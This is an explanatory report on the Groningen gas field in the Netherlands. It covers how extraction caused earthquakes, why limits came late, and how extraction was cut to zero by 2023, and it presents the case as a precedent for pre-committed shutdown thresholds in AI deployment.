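# The closure of the Groningen gas field as a precedent for shutdown thresholds in AI deployment

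## What was the Groningen gas field, and what is a shutdown threshold?

The Groningen gas field lies under the province of Groningen in the north-east Netherlands and is the largest natural gas field in Europe. The Nederlandse Aardolie Maatschappij (NAM), a joint venture of the oil companies Shell and ExxonMobil, found it in 1959 and began extraction in 1963. Within a decade, most Dutch households were cooking and heating with Groningen gas. Extraction also caused almost 1,600 earthquakes by early 2023, in a region with no known natural ones. Extraction ended on 1 October 2023, while a large amount of recoverable gas was still in the ground.

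A shutdown threshold is a value, fixed in advance, at which an activity has to stop, such as a certain earthquake strength or a certain number of earthquakes in a year. This report is about whether limits of this kind, with the restrictions also agreed in advance, could work for artificial intelligence (AI), and what lessons Groningen offers. Groningen is an imperfect example because, although the field had numerical limits from 2017, no rule required it to close if it crossed one.

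In AI, deployment means putting a trained model to use, whether the developer offers it to the public or uses it inside the company. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. Safety testers look mostly for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or guiding a novice through making a pathogen. An AI incident is an event in which a system in use causes harm or comes close to it. A shutdown threshold could be based on evaluation results or on incidents, which would require rather different measurements.

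### The gas, the money and the people in charge

The first public estimate of the field's reserves, about 60 billion cubic metres (bcm), was far too low. *The Termination of Groningen Gas Production* (Boersma, van de Graaff and van Geuns, 2018) puts the amount originally in place at nearly 2,900 bcm, of which NAM had extracted some 2,070 by 2017. About 450 bcm of recoverable gas remained when the field closed.

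The Dutch state held a 40 percent interest in the field from the start. According to Boersma and colleagues, the government at first took 70 percent of gas revenues, and in the mid-1970s it added higher price brackets in which it took 85 and then 95 percent. In 1982 gas brought in 19 percent of all government revenue. The Parliamentary Committee of Inquiry into Natural Gas Extraction in Groningen, in *Groningers before Gas*, puts the state's earnings over the whole life of the field at about 363 billion euros. That figure is based on a calculation by Shell and is part of an inflation-adjusted total of 454 billion for all Dutch gas. JPT, in *Groningen Gas Field To Shut Down for Good*, reported a profit of around 66 billion euros for Shell and ExxonMobil. Extracting less gas would therefore have reduced the state's income most of all.

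NAM operated the wells. The Royal Netherlands Meteorological Institute (KNMI) records the earthquakes. It has had a formal duty since 1986 to contribute to public safety through seismology, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Openbaar verhoor Dost* (2022), the transcript of a hearing in the Dutch lower house. The minister of Economic Affairs makes the decisions. The mining regulator, Staatstoezicht op de Mijnen (SodM, in English State Supervision of Mines), advises on safety. Gasunie Transport Services (GTS), which runs the national pipeline network, advises on security of supply, the requirement that households and industry always have enough gas.

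SodM keeps strictly to its side of this division. After an earthquake in January 2018, it called for a large cut in extraction. It acknowledged that companies and households might run short of gas as a result, but said it was not its role to take this into account (State Supervision of Mines, *Gas production needs to be reduced significantly*, 2018). This is sensible, because a safety regulator that also considers gas shortages may soften its advice. But it left the minister solely responsible for weighing safety against supply, and the minister's own department looked after the gas revenue. The Parliamentary Committee of Inquiry found that the 1963 partnership agreements between the state and the oil companies protected gas revenue and supply but no other public interest.

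### Why taking out gas makes the ground shake

The gas sits in the pores of a sandstone layer about three kilometres down, under a thick seal of rock salt. Before extraction, the gas was at high pressure, which helped carry the weight of the rock above. As NAM took gas out, the pressure fell, so the sand grains bore more of that weight and the layer compacted. The land above sank a little, and for a long time this was the only effect that worried anybody.

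More than 1,100 old faults run through the sandstone. A fault is a fracture along which two blocks of rock can slide, and friction normally holds it in place. It slips when the stress acting along it (the shear stress) exceeds the friction. The friction is roughly proportional to the effective stress, which is the total stress pressing the two sides together minus the pressure of the gas in the pores. Extracting gas lowers that pressure and raises the effective stress, which to some extent locks the faults more firmly.

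Nearly all of the lost gas pressure becomes extra vertical load on the grains. The horizontal load increases less, because the shrinking layer also presses less hard against the rock around it. The difference between vertical and horizontal stress therefore grows, and on a steep fault this difference drives the two sides past each other. The problem is worse where earlier movement has left the sandstone at different heights on either side of the fault. One side then compacts next to rock that compacts less or not at all, which strains the contact between them. A KNMI brochure (2016) summarizes this as uneven contraction of the subsurface.

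NAM's *Groningen Meet- en Regelprotocol* (2017), the "measurement and control protocol" that contained the field's limits, says that some of the stress caused by extraction may leak away through slow slip that nobody feels. It also cites studies in which a change in extraction took two to eight months to show up in the earthquake record. In November 2025, more than two years after extraction ended, a magnitude 3.4 earthquake struck near Delfzijl. The KNMI seismologist Läslo Evers explained, as reported in NL Times' *3.4 magnitude earthquake near Delfzijl third strongest quake Groningen history* (2025), that tension from the extraction remains underground and that faults occasionally release it. Because part of the danger lasts for years after a shutdown, anyone choosing a limit for such a system has to set it well below the level of harm they want to avoid.

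### Magnitude and shaking

Magnitude describes the size of an earthquake at its source on a logarithmic scale. Each whole step up means ten times the ground motion on a seismograph at the same distance and about 32 times the energy. The strongest Groningen earthquake, at Huizinge in 2012, had a magnitude of 3.6. The Committee of Inquiry was comparing energy when it called this earthquake more than thirty times as heavy as a 2.6.

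Small earthquakes are far more common than large ones, and the relationship is fairly regular. Seismologists write the number N of earthquakes per year at or above magnitude M as log N = a − bM, where a reflects how active the area is and b how quickly the numbers fall as magnitude rises. At Groningen b has been close to 1, so earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each additional unit of magnitude. For example, if twenty earthquakes a year have a magnitude of 1.5 or more, about two of them would be 2.5 or more, and one of 3.5 or more would occur about every five years. Because of this regularity, counting harmless tremors helps estimate the odds of a harmful one. The count can't be used to predict when that one will come, and both a and b can change as extraction continues.

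A magnitude 3 earthquake can crack walls in Groningen, though it would attract little attention in Japan or California. The source is only about three kilometres down, whereas natural earthquakes in the south of the country typically start at around ten, so the waves have less rock to spread through before they reach a house. The top layers of clay, peat and sand are soft and amplify the motion, and the builders of the region's brick houses had no reason to plan for sideways forces. In an overview of earthquakes caused by underground works in the Netherlands, Muntendam-Bos wrote that people may feel them, and houses can be damaged, at magnitudes of 1.5 to 2.0. By the end of 2022 residents had filed more than 267,000 damage reports, many of them for houses that earlier earthquakes had already cracked.

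An earthquake affects a building through the movement of the ground beneath it, and magnitude is only an indirect guide to that movement. Engineers therefore also use peak ground acceleration (PGA), the strongest shaking that surface instruments record during an earthquake, expressed as a fraction of gravity (g, or 9.81 metres per second squared). Earthquakes of the same magnitude can produce quite different PGAs in two villages with different soils. The limits in the 2017 protocol applied to the horizontal component of PGA, since buildings are designed to withstand vertical loads.

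PGA is also an incomplete measure, because it doesn't capture how long the shaking lasts. On KNMI's map of one earthquake in 2025, the innermost contour was 0.09 g, close to a tenth of gravity. In a letter about the event, NAM (2025) noted that the main burst of shaking at one station had lasted only about 0.275 seconds, exceptionally short even for Groningen. A longer earthquake with the same peak would have been more damaging to walls. People want to know what an earthquake will do to their house. Probably no single number captures that, so those who draft limits have to use one or more proxies.

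### What a threshold scheme consists of

A hypothetical permit clause can illustrate the four parts of a threshold scheme, although nothing of the kind existed at Groningen. Under this clause, if KNMI records an earthquake of magnitude 3.5 or higher in the field, the operator must shut all wells within seven days, and if it fails to do so, the regulator closes them. The first part is the indicator, which is the thing being measured (here magnitude). The second is the limit, the value that triggers a response (3.5). The third is the response rule, which sets out what must happen after the limit is crossed, who must do it and how soon. The fourth is somebody with the authority to enforce the rule against an unwilling operator (here the regulator).

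Any of these can be weak even when the others look impressive. With an excellent indicator but no limit, people can watch a number rise for years and keep arguing about whether it is high enough to act on. With a limit but no response rule, everyone knows when the limit has been crossed, but what to do about it is still undecided. A response rule that nobody can enforce depends on the goodwill of the party that loses money by obeying it.

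Indicators can also follow either single events or trends. Magnitude and PGA are event indicators, since they measure the severity of one earthquake. The number of earthquakes in the past twelve months is a trend indicator. A trend can give warning before a serious earthquake, but it is less clear evidence because a year with many earthquakes may be chance. An event indicator is hard to dispute, but a severe earthquake may already have damaged buildings by the time the indicator crosses its threshold.

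Compared with the imaginary clause, Groningen after 2017 had strong indicators and clear limits, but a different type of response rule. Under NAM's protocol, when a limit was crossed, the company would analyse what had happened and propose measures. At the highest level, the minister would weigh the interests of society and decide. The minister could order NAM to extract less, but was not obliged to.

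Pre-commitment would supply that obligation. To pre-commit is to bind oneself or others now to a later response, so that withholding it brings a penalty or breaks the law. A contract with a penalty does this to a degree, and a statute that a court will enforce does it more strongly. A published number or a sincere statement of intent does not do it alone. The argument for pre-commitment is that when a threshold is crossed, the losses from stopping are immediate and easy to count, while the benefit is a lower chance of something that may not have happened anyway, so even a conscientious decision-maker will find reasons to wait for more data. There is also a serious argument against it. Whoever sets the limit knows less than the people who will have to live with it, and a binding rule may force a stop that everyone by then considers a mistake.

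A promise to stop is of little use if stopping is not feasible when the time comes. Groningen gas contains about 14 percent nitrogen, and Dutch stoves and boilers were built for it. Imported gas is richer, so someone has to dilute it with nitrogen or convert the appliances. Boersma and colleagues reported in 2018 that when the minister asked the gas network company for extra nitrogen capacity, the expected wait was about four years. The Parliamentary Committee of Inquiry thought the ministry had overstated such obstacles, and pointed out that there were other, sometimes expensive, ways to keep the gas flowing. But somebody had to choose and pay for these alternatives before an emergency, and there was little pressure to do so as long as no rule required a stop. Civil servants at the Ministry of Finance had warned as early as 1963 that the partnership needed proper arrangements for its own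 ending, but the state and the oil companies signed without them.

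## Why did recorded earthquakes bring no limit on extraction before 2014?

From 1986, KNMI recorded earthquakes near the northern gas fields, and experts studied them at the government's request. But until 2014, no rule required anyone to extract less gas once earthquakes reached a set number or shaking reached a set strength. For most of that period, the people in charge believed that a dangerous earthquake could not happen at Groningen, so they saw nothing for such a rule to prevent.

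### From the first earthquake to the 1995 network

On Boxing Day 1986 an earthquake shook Assen, where NAM has its headquarters, south of the Groningen field. Meent van der Sluis, a geographer who lived there, blamed gas extraction, and a NAM spokesman dismissed this as a fairy tale. KNMI also denied the link. The Parliamentary Committee of Inquiry into Natural Gas Extraction in Groningen, which reconstructed these events in 2023, dates the first questions about such a link to 1976. That year people in Loppersum, above the Groningen field, felt three light tremors, but no seismometer was close enough to measure them.

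In April 1990, MIT researchers checking NAM's forecasts of land subsidence judged it very unlikely that extraction would cause an earthquake. They estimated a less than 10 percent chance of an earthquake of magnitude 3 or more over the next fifty years. A year later, KNMI registered the first earthquake in the Groningen field, at Middelstum, with a magnitude of 2.4. A magnitude 3.0 earthquake followed in 2003.

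In the autumn of 1991 two ministers appointed a committee, the Begeleidingscommissie Onderzoek Aardbevingen, to supervise research into the cause of the earthquakes. It reported its conclusions in *Eindrapport multidisciplinair onderzoek naar de relatie tussen gaswinning en aardbevingen in Noord-Nederland* (1993). Researchers in Delft had modelled the stresses around Eleveld, a smaller gas field with good earthquake recordings. They found that extraction could make faults slip and, under certain conditions, cause earthquakes that people could feel. NAM's head of subsidence and KNMI's head of seismology both sat on the committee, so the company and the institute that had denied the link now endorsed it. The members also agreed that even the largest earthquake they expected carried only a small chance of slight damage, in a limited area.

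The committee had tested instruments in a borehole at Finsterwolde, 300 metres down, where there is less noise than at the surface. In fourteen months the instruments picked up fourteen small tremors, two of which residents had felt. *Hazard and risk assessments for induced seismicity in Groningen* (van Elk, Doornhof and colleagues, 2018) reports that a network of such borehole instruments has covered the Groningen area since 1995. The network could detect earthquakes from about magnitude 1.5, according to *Data-driven spatiotemporal assessment of the event-size distribution*.

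Extraction meanwhile rose and fell for reasons unrelated to earthquakes. *From checking deterministic predictions to probabilities, scenarios and control loops* (2018), by De Waal, Muntendam-Bos and Roest of SodM, describes the policy. In the early 1970s the Netherlands sold Groningen gas quickly because it expected cheap nuclear power to make the gas worth less. When that didn't happen, the government gave priority to smaller fields and kept Groningen as a reserve for periods of high demand. After 2000 the smaller fields began to run down, and Groningen had to make up the difference.

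| Period | Gas extracted per year | Earthquakes recorded in the field | Magnitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | More than 90 bcm in 1976 | None, though residents felt three tremors in 1976 | Not measured |
| 1991–2000 | 42 bcm in 1996, falling to 21 bcm in 2000 | About 5 to 10 a year | 2.4 (1991), 2.9 (1994) |
| 2001–2012 | Higher again as smaller fields declined | Increasing, especially after 2003 | 3.0 (2003), 3.5 (2006), 3.6 (2012) |
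| 2013 | 54 bcm | Well over 100 | About 30 of magnitude 1.5 or more |

The totals overstate the increase somewhat, because better instruments find more small earthquakes. The connection with yearly extraction was hard to see at first, because extraction halved between 1996 and 2000 while earthquakes became slightly more common. De Waal and colleagues place the break in the trend in 2003, but say they recognised it only in hindsight.

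### A ceiling that kept rising

Officials relied more on an estimate of the largest possible earthquake than on the number of earthquakes. Experts revised this estimate several times, always upward.

| Year | Who made the estimate | Largest magnitude expected | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | MIT | 3.0 | Study supporting the check of NAM's subsidence forecasts |
| 1993 | Begeleidingscommissie Onderzoek Aardbevingen | About 3 | Computer models of the Eleveld field |
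| 1993 | The same committee | 3.3 | Statistics of all earthquakes in the north since 1986 |
| 1995 | KNMI | 3.3 to 3.5 | Statistics of the longer record |
| 1998 | KNMI | 3.8 | The same, with newer data |
| 2004 | KNMI | 3.9 | Probability distribution fitted to the record |
| January 2013 | SodM | No maximum; up to 5.0 not excluded | Statistics of the Groningen field alone, with a changing rate |

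De Waal and colleagues give 3.7 as the 1998 estimate of the maximum expected magnitude and date the last KNMI estimate to 2006, the year a journal published it. These differences hardly matter, because the estimate rose from 3.3 in 1993 to 3.9 in 2004, an increase of about eightfold in the energy of the worst expected earthquake.

Some of this increase is a statistical effect. Because large earthquakes are rare, the largest one on record tends to get larger as the record gets longer, even if nothing changes underground. An estimate that relies on that record will rise with it. KNMI also combined the data from all the northern gas fields and assumed that the yearly number of earthquakes was constant, although it was increasing at Groningen.

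KNMI's 2004 study estimated an 84 percent chance that the largest earthquake would stay at or below magnitude 3.9. At the 95 percent level that researchers generally use, the figure was 4.0, which still left a 5 percent chance of a larger earthquake. But the summary featured 3.9, and everyone treated it as an absolute maximum. NAM's former director Van de Leemput told the Committee of Inquiry that he had understood it as "a solid upper limit". The Committee found it hard to understand why KNMI's researchers never corrected this reading.

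Earthquakes were not expected to exceed magnitude 3.9 or cause more than light damage, so safety seemed settled and there was little reason to plan for a stop. The damage was treated as an expense. NAM was liable for it under civil law, and the claims came to a tiny fraction of the gas revenue. On these assumptions, a limit above 3.9 would never have been reached, and a lower one would have shut down the country's main gas supply over light damage such as cracked plaster.

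SodM's approach fitted this view. De Waal and colleagues explain that the regulator took the level of extraction as given and checked NAM's predictions against measurements. If the ground sank or shook more than NAM had predicted, SodM asked for a new prediction. NAM's forecast of maximum subsidence was 100 centimetres in 1971, 30 in 1977, 65 in 1984 and 36 in 1990. In effect, SodM had a response rule, but it required only an updated forecast, and extraction could continue as before.

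In August 2006, an earthquake of magnitude 3.5 near Middelstum led to more than 400 damage claims. According to the Committee of Inquiry, SodM could have concluded then what it concluded six years later, but it lacked the expertise. The lower house of parliament did not respond to the earthquake.

### Huizinge

On 16 August 2012, an earthquake of magnitude 3.6 struck near the village of Huizinge. The shaking lasted longer than in earlier earthquakes, and people ran out of their houses. KNMI measured a peak ground acceleration of 0.087 g, roughly what a natural earthquake of magnitude 5.8 had caused at Roermond, in the south, in 1992. Residents filed more than 2,000 damage claims. *Liability and Damage Claim Issues in Induced Earthquakes* (Bal, Smyrou and Bulder, 2019) reports that NAM later estimated that about 80 percent of these claims were related to the earthquake.

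The national reaction was muted, according to the volume of *Groningers boven gas* that covers 2012 to 2017, part of the Dutch report by the Committee of Inquiry (Parlementaire enquêtecommissie aardgaswinning Groningen). Two members of parliament put written questions to the minister, but no debate followed, and the subject played no part in the general election that September.

On 5 September a residents' group, the Groninger Bodem Beweging, held a meeting in Middelstum. Hans Roest, an inspector at SodM who had led some of the modelling for the 1993 study, heard somebody ask who was looking after residents' safety. He thought the answer was SodM, and took the question back to his colleagues.

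SodM did not normally do its own research and depended on KNMI for seismology. But KNMI and the research institute TNO said they had no capacity to start straight away. By coincidence, SodM had two inspectors with the right background, Annemarie Muntendam-Bos and Hans de Waal, who asked permission to look at the data themselves. They used only earthquakes from the Groningen field and dropped the assumption that the yearly number of earthquakes was constant. Within weeks they found that the number of earthquakes appeared to follow changes in yearly extraction with a delay of six to twelve months.

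They also concluded that the data did not support any maximum magnitude, and that an earthquake of up to 5.0 could not be ruled out. An earthquake that strong might collapse buildings and kill people. In January 2013 SodM judged the risk to be high and advised the minister to reduce extraction as fast and as far as realistically possible. De Waal and colleagues write that NAM's own studies later confirmed the results. They are defending their own work, but the Committee of Inquiry also found that NAM, its shareholders, TNO and KNMI had all had to accept the main conclusions.

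SodM's advice didn't specify the size of the cut, because SodM kept out of questions of supply and didn't know how much Groningen gas the country needed. The minister had to decide how large a cut was realistic, and he depended on his civil servants for the figures.

### Studies first, and a record year

The ministry had known of SodM's first findings since late September 2012. Its officials had already discussed whether an immediate cut was the only way to reduce the risk quickly. The only one with a geological background argued that uncertainty was no reason to wait. In November GasTerra, the company that sold the gas, told the ministry how much gas from other fields the country could convert to Groningen quality. GasTerra calculated that 27 bcm a year from Groningen, about 20 bcm less than the field was producing, would be enough for security of supply.

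According to the Committee of Inquiry, the civil servants passed none of this on to the outgoing minister, Maxime Verhagen, and did not tell his successor, Henk Kamp, about GasTerra's figure. In their briefing for Kamp, they emphasised the scientific uncertainty and warned of panic on the gas market if he cut extraction in midwinter.

On 25 January 2013 Kamp wrote to parliament. A chronology by SP Groningen, the provincial branch of the Socialist Party, quotes his letter as putting the maximum magnitude "somewhere between 4 and 5". So the minister had given up the old ceiling on magnitude, but he did not limit extraction. He commissioned fourteen studies and asked NAM for a new production plan by December.

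While the studies were under way, extraction rose to 54 bcm, the highest level in decades. The field had a production cap, unrelated to earthquakes, that allowed an average of 42.5 bcm a year over ten years. Because the cap applied to the total for the decade, one very high year did not break it. Since 2010 GasTerra had treated the cap as a sales target and paid bonuses for getting close to it. The company looked for new customers, persuaded power stations to switch to Groningen gas and mixed it into other supplies.

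In May 2013, after a cold spring, GasTerra warned the ministry that the year's total would be unusually high and that there was still time to influence it. In June, officials told the company to carry on. One wrote that the figure "only shows that NL needs Groningen very much". GasTerra's supervisory board, which included a government representative, later gave the company ten out of ten for its sales that year. The state earned 15.3 billion euros from natural gas in 2013. In 2014, Kamp gave parliament three reasons for the record, and the mixing was not among them.

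### Why safety carried so little weight

In February 2015, the Dutch Safety Board, an independent body that investigates accidents and safety failures, concluded that the earthquake risk to residents had not influenced decisions about Groningen between 1959 and January 2014. Space Daily's *Dutch put production before safety in quake hit area* quotes the Board as finding that maximum production came first. The Board described the companies and the ministry as a "closed system", according to Fox Business' *Report says Dutch authorities, energy companies put gas revenues ahead*. It also criticised SodM for a lack of independence and NAM for inadequate research, according to DutchNews' *Public safety downplayed for profits in Groningen gas fields* (2015). Residents had received repeated reassurances and had no part in the decisions.

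Resilience's *Quakes in Gas Fields Ignored for Years, Dutch Agency Finds* reports that the Board called on NAM and the ministry to acknowledge that they had not taken due care of people's safety. Kamp and NAM's director apologised that year, according to *Gas Extraction and Earthquakes in the Netherlands* (2025).

Eight years later the Committee of Inquiry, which could hear witnesses under oath and demand internal documents, reached much the same conclusion and explained it in more detail. No one in the partnership between the state and the oil companies was really responsible for safety. Civil servants regarded it as SodM's job, and the companies took it to mean the safety of their own workers. When the Committee asked officials which public interests they had represented, several did not mention safety. Stan Dessens, who sat on the partnership's supervisory board for the state, said that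 even after Huizinge he had thought mainly about damage and how to repair it. Mining law did not explicitly protect people living near the field until 2017.

The Committee also found that the experts formed a small circle. KNMI, TNO, Delft, SodM and NAM had worked together since the early 1990s and largely decided what was researched. This helps explain why a misreading of KNMI's figure of 3.9 lasted eight years, and why it took two inspectors working outside their usual role to correct it.

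Several former heads of SodM told the Committee that earthquakes this strong would have led to an immediate stop at a smaller gas field. They were speaking years later about a hypothetical case. If they are right, the regulator had a rough idea of how much shaking was too much, but the limit was unwritten and easy to set aside for the field that mattered most to the country's gas supply.

### The case for waiting

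Kamp told the Committee that in January 2013 he did not yet have the knowledge he needed for a considered decision. He had reason to say this, because SodM's analysis was only a few months old and contradicted twenty years of expert opinion. The year of studies did not settle the matter either. In November 2013 the Technische Begeleidingscommissie Ondergrond (2013), a technical advisory committee, reported a 1 percent chance of an earthquake above magnitude 5.4 within ten years, and stressed how uncertain such forecasts were. For the area where the rock had compacted most, it estimated a 0.2 percent chance per year that peak ground acceleration would exceed 0.57 g.

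NAM's later research lowered that last figure considerably. Van Elk and colleagues, several of whom worked for NAM or Shell, put the highest value at the same probability at 0.21 g for 2016 to 2021. Part of the difference came from lower extraction and the rest from better data. The 2013 map had used a shaking formula based on natural earthquakes in southern Europe and had assumed soft soil everywhere. Julian Bommer, one of the co-authors, objects more broadly in *Earthquake hazard and risk analysis for natural and induced seismicity* (2022) that authorities tend to respond to man-made earthquakes by restricting the activity without first calculating how the shaking would affect actual buildings. For natural earthquakes, engineers make that calculation and strengthen the buildings.

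KNMI's old ceiling of 3.9 may have been a good estimate of the largest earthquake that gas extraction could cause at Groningen. *Production-induced seismicity indicates a low risk of strong earthquakes* (Boitz, Langenbruch and Shapiro, 2024) puts that maximum at around magnitude 4, on a slightly different scale from KNMI's, and no earthquake there has yet exceeded 3.6. The serious mistake was to assume that any earthquake below the ceiling would be harmless, which the Huizinge earthquake had disproved before the minister made his decision.

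Uncertainty is also a weak defence of the rise in extraction in 2013, because Kamp could have held extraction at the previous year's level while the studies ran. The Committee of Inquiry thought he should have cut it as a precaution.

The ministry's other defence was security of supply. Officials argued that a shortage would also endanger people, leaving hospitals unheated and old people freezing in their homes. That danger was real in principle, but before Huizinge nobody had calculated how much Groningen gas the country needed, and the figure GasTerra produced in November 2012 allowed for a large cut. The Committee pointed out that the government could also have disconnected large industrial users first in an acute shortage, although it had not yet arranged the authority to do so. When the Committee put GasTerra's figure to Kamp in 2022, he maintained that knowing it would not have changed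 his decision.

The oil companies also worried that if the government accepted that less extraction was safer, there would be no obvious place to stop before zero. Shell called this an "anchorless quagmire" in an internal memo of April 2015. Partly for this reason, NAM and its shareholders had resisted cuts since 2012 and lobbied for a fixed level of extraction over a fixed period. They too wanted a number agreed in advance, but one that would protect extraction from further cuts.

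## How was extraction cut to zero, and has the closure held?

Between January 2014 and October 2023, the limit on Groningen gas extraction fell from 42.5 billion cubic metres (bcm) a year to zero in more than ten steps. Each step required a new decision rather than following automatically from an earthquake threshold fixed beforehand. Ministers first considered how much gas NAM could safely extract, and later the minimum the country needed.

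| Date | Limit in bcm | Who decided | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 January 2014 | 42.5 for 2014 and for 2015, 40 for 2016; at most 3 a year around Loppersum | Minister Kamp | The studies after Huizinge, SodM's advice |
| December 2014 | 39.4 for 2015 | Kamp | SodM's advice, an earthquake near the city of Groningen |
| June 2015 | 30 for 2015 | Kamp | SodM's advice, new figures on gas demand |
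| 18 November 2015 | 27 for 2015–16 | Council of State | Appeals from the region |
| September 2016 | 24 a year for five years | Kamp | The 2015 ruling, SodM's advice |
| May 2017 | 21.6 from October 2017 | Kamp | SodM's advice after more frequent earthquakes |
| 15 November 2017 | 21.6 for at most another year | Council of State | Appeals from the region |
| 29 March 2018 | Below 12 by October 2022, zero by 2030 | Cabinet | The Zeerijp earthquake, SodM's advice, the 2017 ruling |
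| November 2018 | 19.4 for 2018–19 | Minister Wiebes | The court's deadline, lower demand |
| September 2019 | 11.8 for 2019–20; zero in a normal year from mid-2022 | Wiebes | An earthquake at Westerwijtwerd, more nitrogen |
| September 2020 | 8.1 for 2020–21 | Wiebes | Lower demand |
| September 2021 | 3.9 for 2021–22, later raised to 4.5 | Minister Blok, then State Secretary Vijlbrief | Lower demand, then a late nitrogen plant |
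| September 2022 | 2.8 for 2022–23 | Vijlbrief | The minimum flow that kept the wells usable |
| June 2023 | Zero from 1 October 2023 | Cabinet | The promise to close, enough other gas |
| April 2024 | Extraction forbidden by law | Parliament | The wish to make the closure permanent |

From late 2015, the limits applied to gas years, which run from October to September. They were set for a winter of average temperature, and NAM could extract more in a severe one.

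### The first cuts and the Council of State

In January 2014 Henk Kamp ordered NAM to cut extraction by 80 percent at five groups of wells around Loppersum, where the rock had compacted most. SodM had wanted those wells closed altogether. Kamp's limit for the whole field, 42.5 bcm, was exactly the yearly average that the old production cap had already allowed, though it was well below the 54 bcm extracted in 2013. His first decision therefore changed where NAM extracted gas more than how much.

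In September 2014 a magnitude 2.8 earthquake struck near Garmerwolde, just outside the city of Groningen and well away from Loppersum. Kamp lowered the extraction limit that December and twice more in the first half of 2015, when the Dutch Safety Board also published its report on the neglect of residents' safety.

Residents, municipalities and environmental groups had meanwhile appealed to the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court. In April 2015 an interim ruling by one of its judges stopped extraction around Loppersum, except when the rest of the field could not meet demand. On 18 November 2015 the court annulled Kamp's decision on the whole field. It found that he had not properly explained why extraction couldn't be lower, given the danger to residents. Until he made a new decision, NAM could extract 27 bcm a year. GasTerra had told the ministry in 2012 that this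 amount would be enough.

Kamp's next decision, in 2016, allowed 24 bcm a year for five years, and in 2017 he cut the limit by a further 10 percent. The Council of State annulled these decisions too, on 15 November 2017. Kamp had treated the country's demand for Groningen gas as the minimum that had to be extracted. The court wanted to know what the government could do to lower that demand, and how soon. It gave the minister a year to make a better-reasoned decision and left the limit of 21.6 bcm in place until then.

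In both rulings, the judges reviewed the minister's reasons. They did not set a number or strength of earthquakes that would make extraction unlawful, or order the field to close. But their review meant that the minister had to show that the country needed a given level of extraction, whereas before 2015 residents and SodM had to show that it was dangerous.

### The decision to stop

On 8 January 2018 a magnitude 3.4 earthquake struck at Zeerijp, and SodM advised a limit of 12 bcm. Later that month, around ten thousand people marched through the city of Groningen with torches. On 29 March Eric Wiebes, who had succeeded Kamp as minister the previous October, announced that extraction would end by 2030.

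The cabinet promised to cut extraction below 12 bcm by October 2022, because it expected to need several years to reduce demand. The limit for the first gas year after the announcement was 19.4 bcm, over 60% more than the 12 bcm SodM had advised.

Parliament then changed how the yearly limit was set. Previously, NAM drew up a production plan and the minister approved it, with or without conditions. Under the Act of 17 October 2018, the pipeline operator GTS estimates each year how much Groningen gas users will need. The minister weighs that estimate against residents' safety, then decides how much NAM must extract and how it must spread extraction across the field. NAM can't extract less because the gas is unprofitable or more because the price is high.

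This removed the operator's commercial interest from the decision, including the kind of sales drive that had increased extraction in 2013. The Act still left the decision to the minister's judgement, because it set no level of shaking or number of earthquakes at which extraction had to stop.

Another magnitude 3.4 earthquake, at Westerwijtwerd in May 2019, added to the pressure. That September Wiebes set the next limit at 11.8 bcm, three years earlier than promised, and announced that from mid-2022 the country would need no Groningen gas in a year with normal weather. Some wells would stay available for severe cold.

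### Earthquakes, courts and politics

Reuters' *Netherlands to end Groningen gas production by Oct 1* attributes the decision to end extraction quickly to the 2018 earthquake at Zeerijp. The timing fits, since the cabinet decided to close the field within three months of the earthquake. But the earthquake's strength can't be the whole explanation, because the earlier one at Huizinge released about twice as much energy and extraction rose the following year.

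The gas had become much more expensive to extract in the intervening years, as *Groningen Gas* (2019), a study first published by The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, describes. A new law reversed the burden of proof, so NAM had to pay for a crack unless it could show that an earthquake had not caused it. It usually couldn't, even for houses on the edge of the field where earthquakes probably had little to do with the damage. Homeowners also gained a right to compensation for lost property value, and residents could claim for psychological harm. Under a strict safety norm, continued extraction would require strengthening many houses. The study puts the cost of long-term extraction at several tens of billions of euros and concludes that by 2017 the field had become a major liability for Shell and ExxonMobil.

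This helps explain why companies that had lobbied against cuts as late as 2015 accepted closure three years later. The study itself gives a broader reason, the loss of the "social license to operate", meaning the public's willingness to let the industry continue. It includes in this the earthquakes, sympathy for people with damaged houses, worry about climate change and the votes politicians had started to lose by defending extraction. This is a fair description of Dutch politics at the time, but it is hard to test as an explanation because almost anything that turned people against the gas industry counts as evidence for it.

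The coalition agreement of October 2017 shows roughly what the government would have done without the Zeerijp earthquake. The four coalition parties planned to reduce extraction by about 1.5 bcm over their whole term. A month later, the Council of State's ruling obliged Wiebes to reconsider, so a larger cut was likely in 2018 even without the earthquake. But nobody in government was yet proposing to cut extraction to zero. Most plausibly, the courts forced a new decision, the liabilities made closure acceptable to the companies, and the earthquake made a modest cut politically impossible.

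### How the country learned to do without the gas

The extraction limit now depended on users' need for Groningen gas, so extraction could fall only as fast as that need did. After March 2018, the government took several measures at once to reduce the need.

The quickest way to reduce the need for Groningen gas was to dilute imported gas with nitrogen. GTS bought more nitrogen, and the state paid for a large new nitrogen plant at Zuidbroek. The biggest Dutch industrial users had to switch to other gas or another source of energy. Germany, Belgium and France, which had also bought Groningen gas for decades, converted their appliances district by district so that exports could shrink. NAM's underground store at Norg, which had held Groningen gas for the winter, began to take diluted imported gas instead.

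These measures had to cover both volume, the total amount of gas users burn in a year, and capacity, the amount they need per hour on the coldest day. A country can have plenty of gas over the year and still run short on a freezing morning if its pipelines and storage sites can't deliver it fast enough. Groningen was very good at meeting such peaks, so the cabinet wanted to keep some wells in reserve after the field's yearly volume was no longer needed.

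The timetable also depended heavily on one building project, the Zuidbroek plant. In January 2022 the government warned that it might need to extract 7.6 bcm that gas year, nearly twice the limit it had set the previous September, because the plant was late and Germany needed more gas than expected. The announcement caused an outcry in Groningen. Vijlbrief, who became responsible for the gas field that month, eventually kept extraction to 4.5 bcm.

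Most of this could have been done earlier, since nitrogen plants and industrial burners take years, not decades, to build. The closure took nine years from the first cap in part because the government didn't begin a full programme to reduce demand until the fifth year.

### Closing during a gas crisis

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and cut off most of its gas supplies to Europe over the following months. Gas prices rose to record levels while the Groningen field, one of the world's larger gas fields, was almost idle. Foreign governments and companies urged the Netherlands to extract more.

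The cabinet refused, but postponed the final step. From October 2022 NAM extracted only what it needed to keep the installations working, which Reuters puts at around 3 bcm a year. In June 2023 the cabinet announced that this too would end on 1 October. DW's *Netherlands closes Groningen gas field over quake fears* (2023) reports that the ministry made an exception for the following winter, when NAM could restart wells if temperatures stayed around minus 6.5 degrees Celsius for several days. The last phase therefore did have a numerical trigger, but it was for resuming extraction. In January 2024, with frost on the way, NAM briefly started up some wells at a low rate to have them ready.

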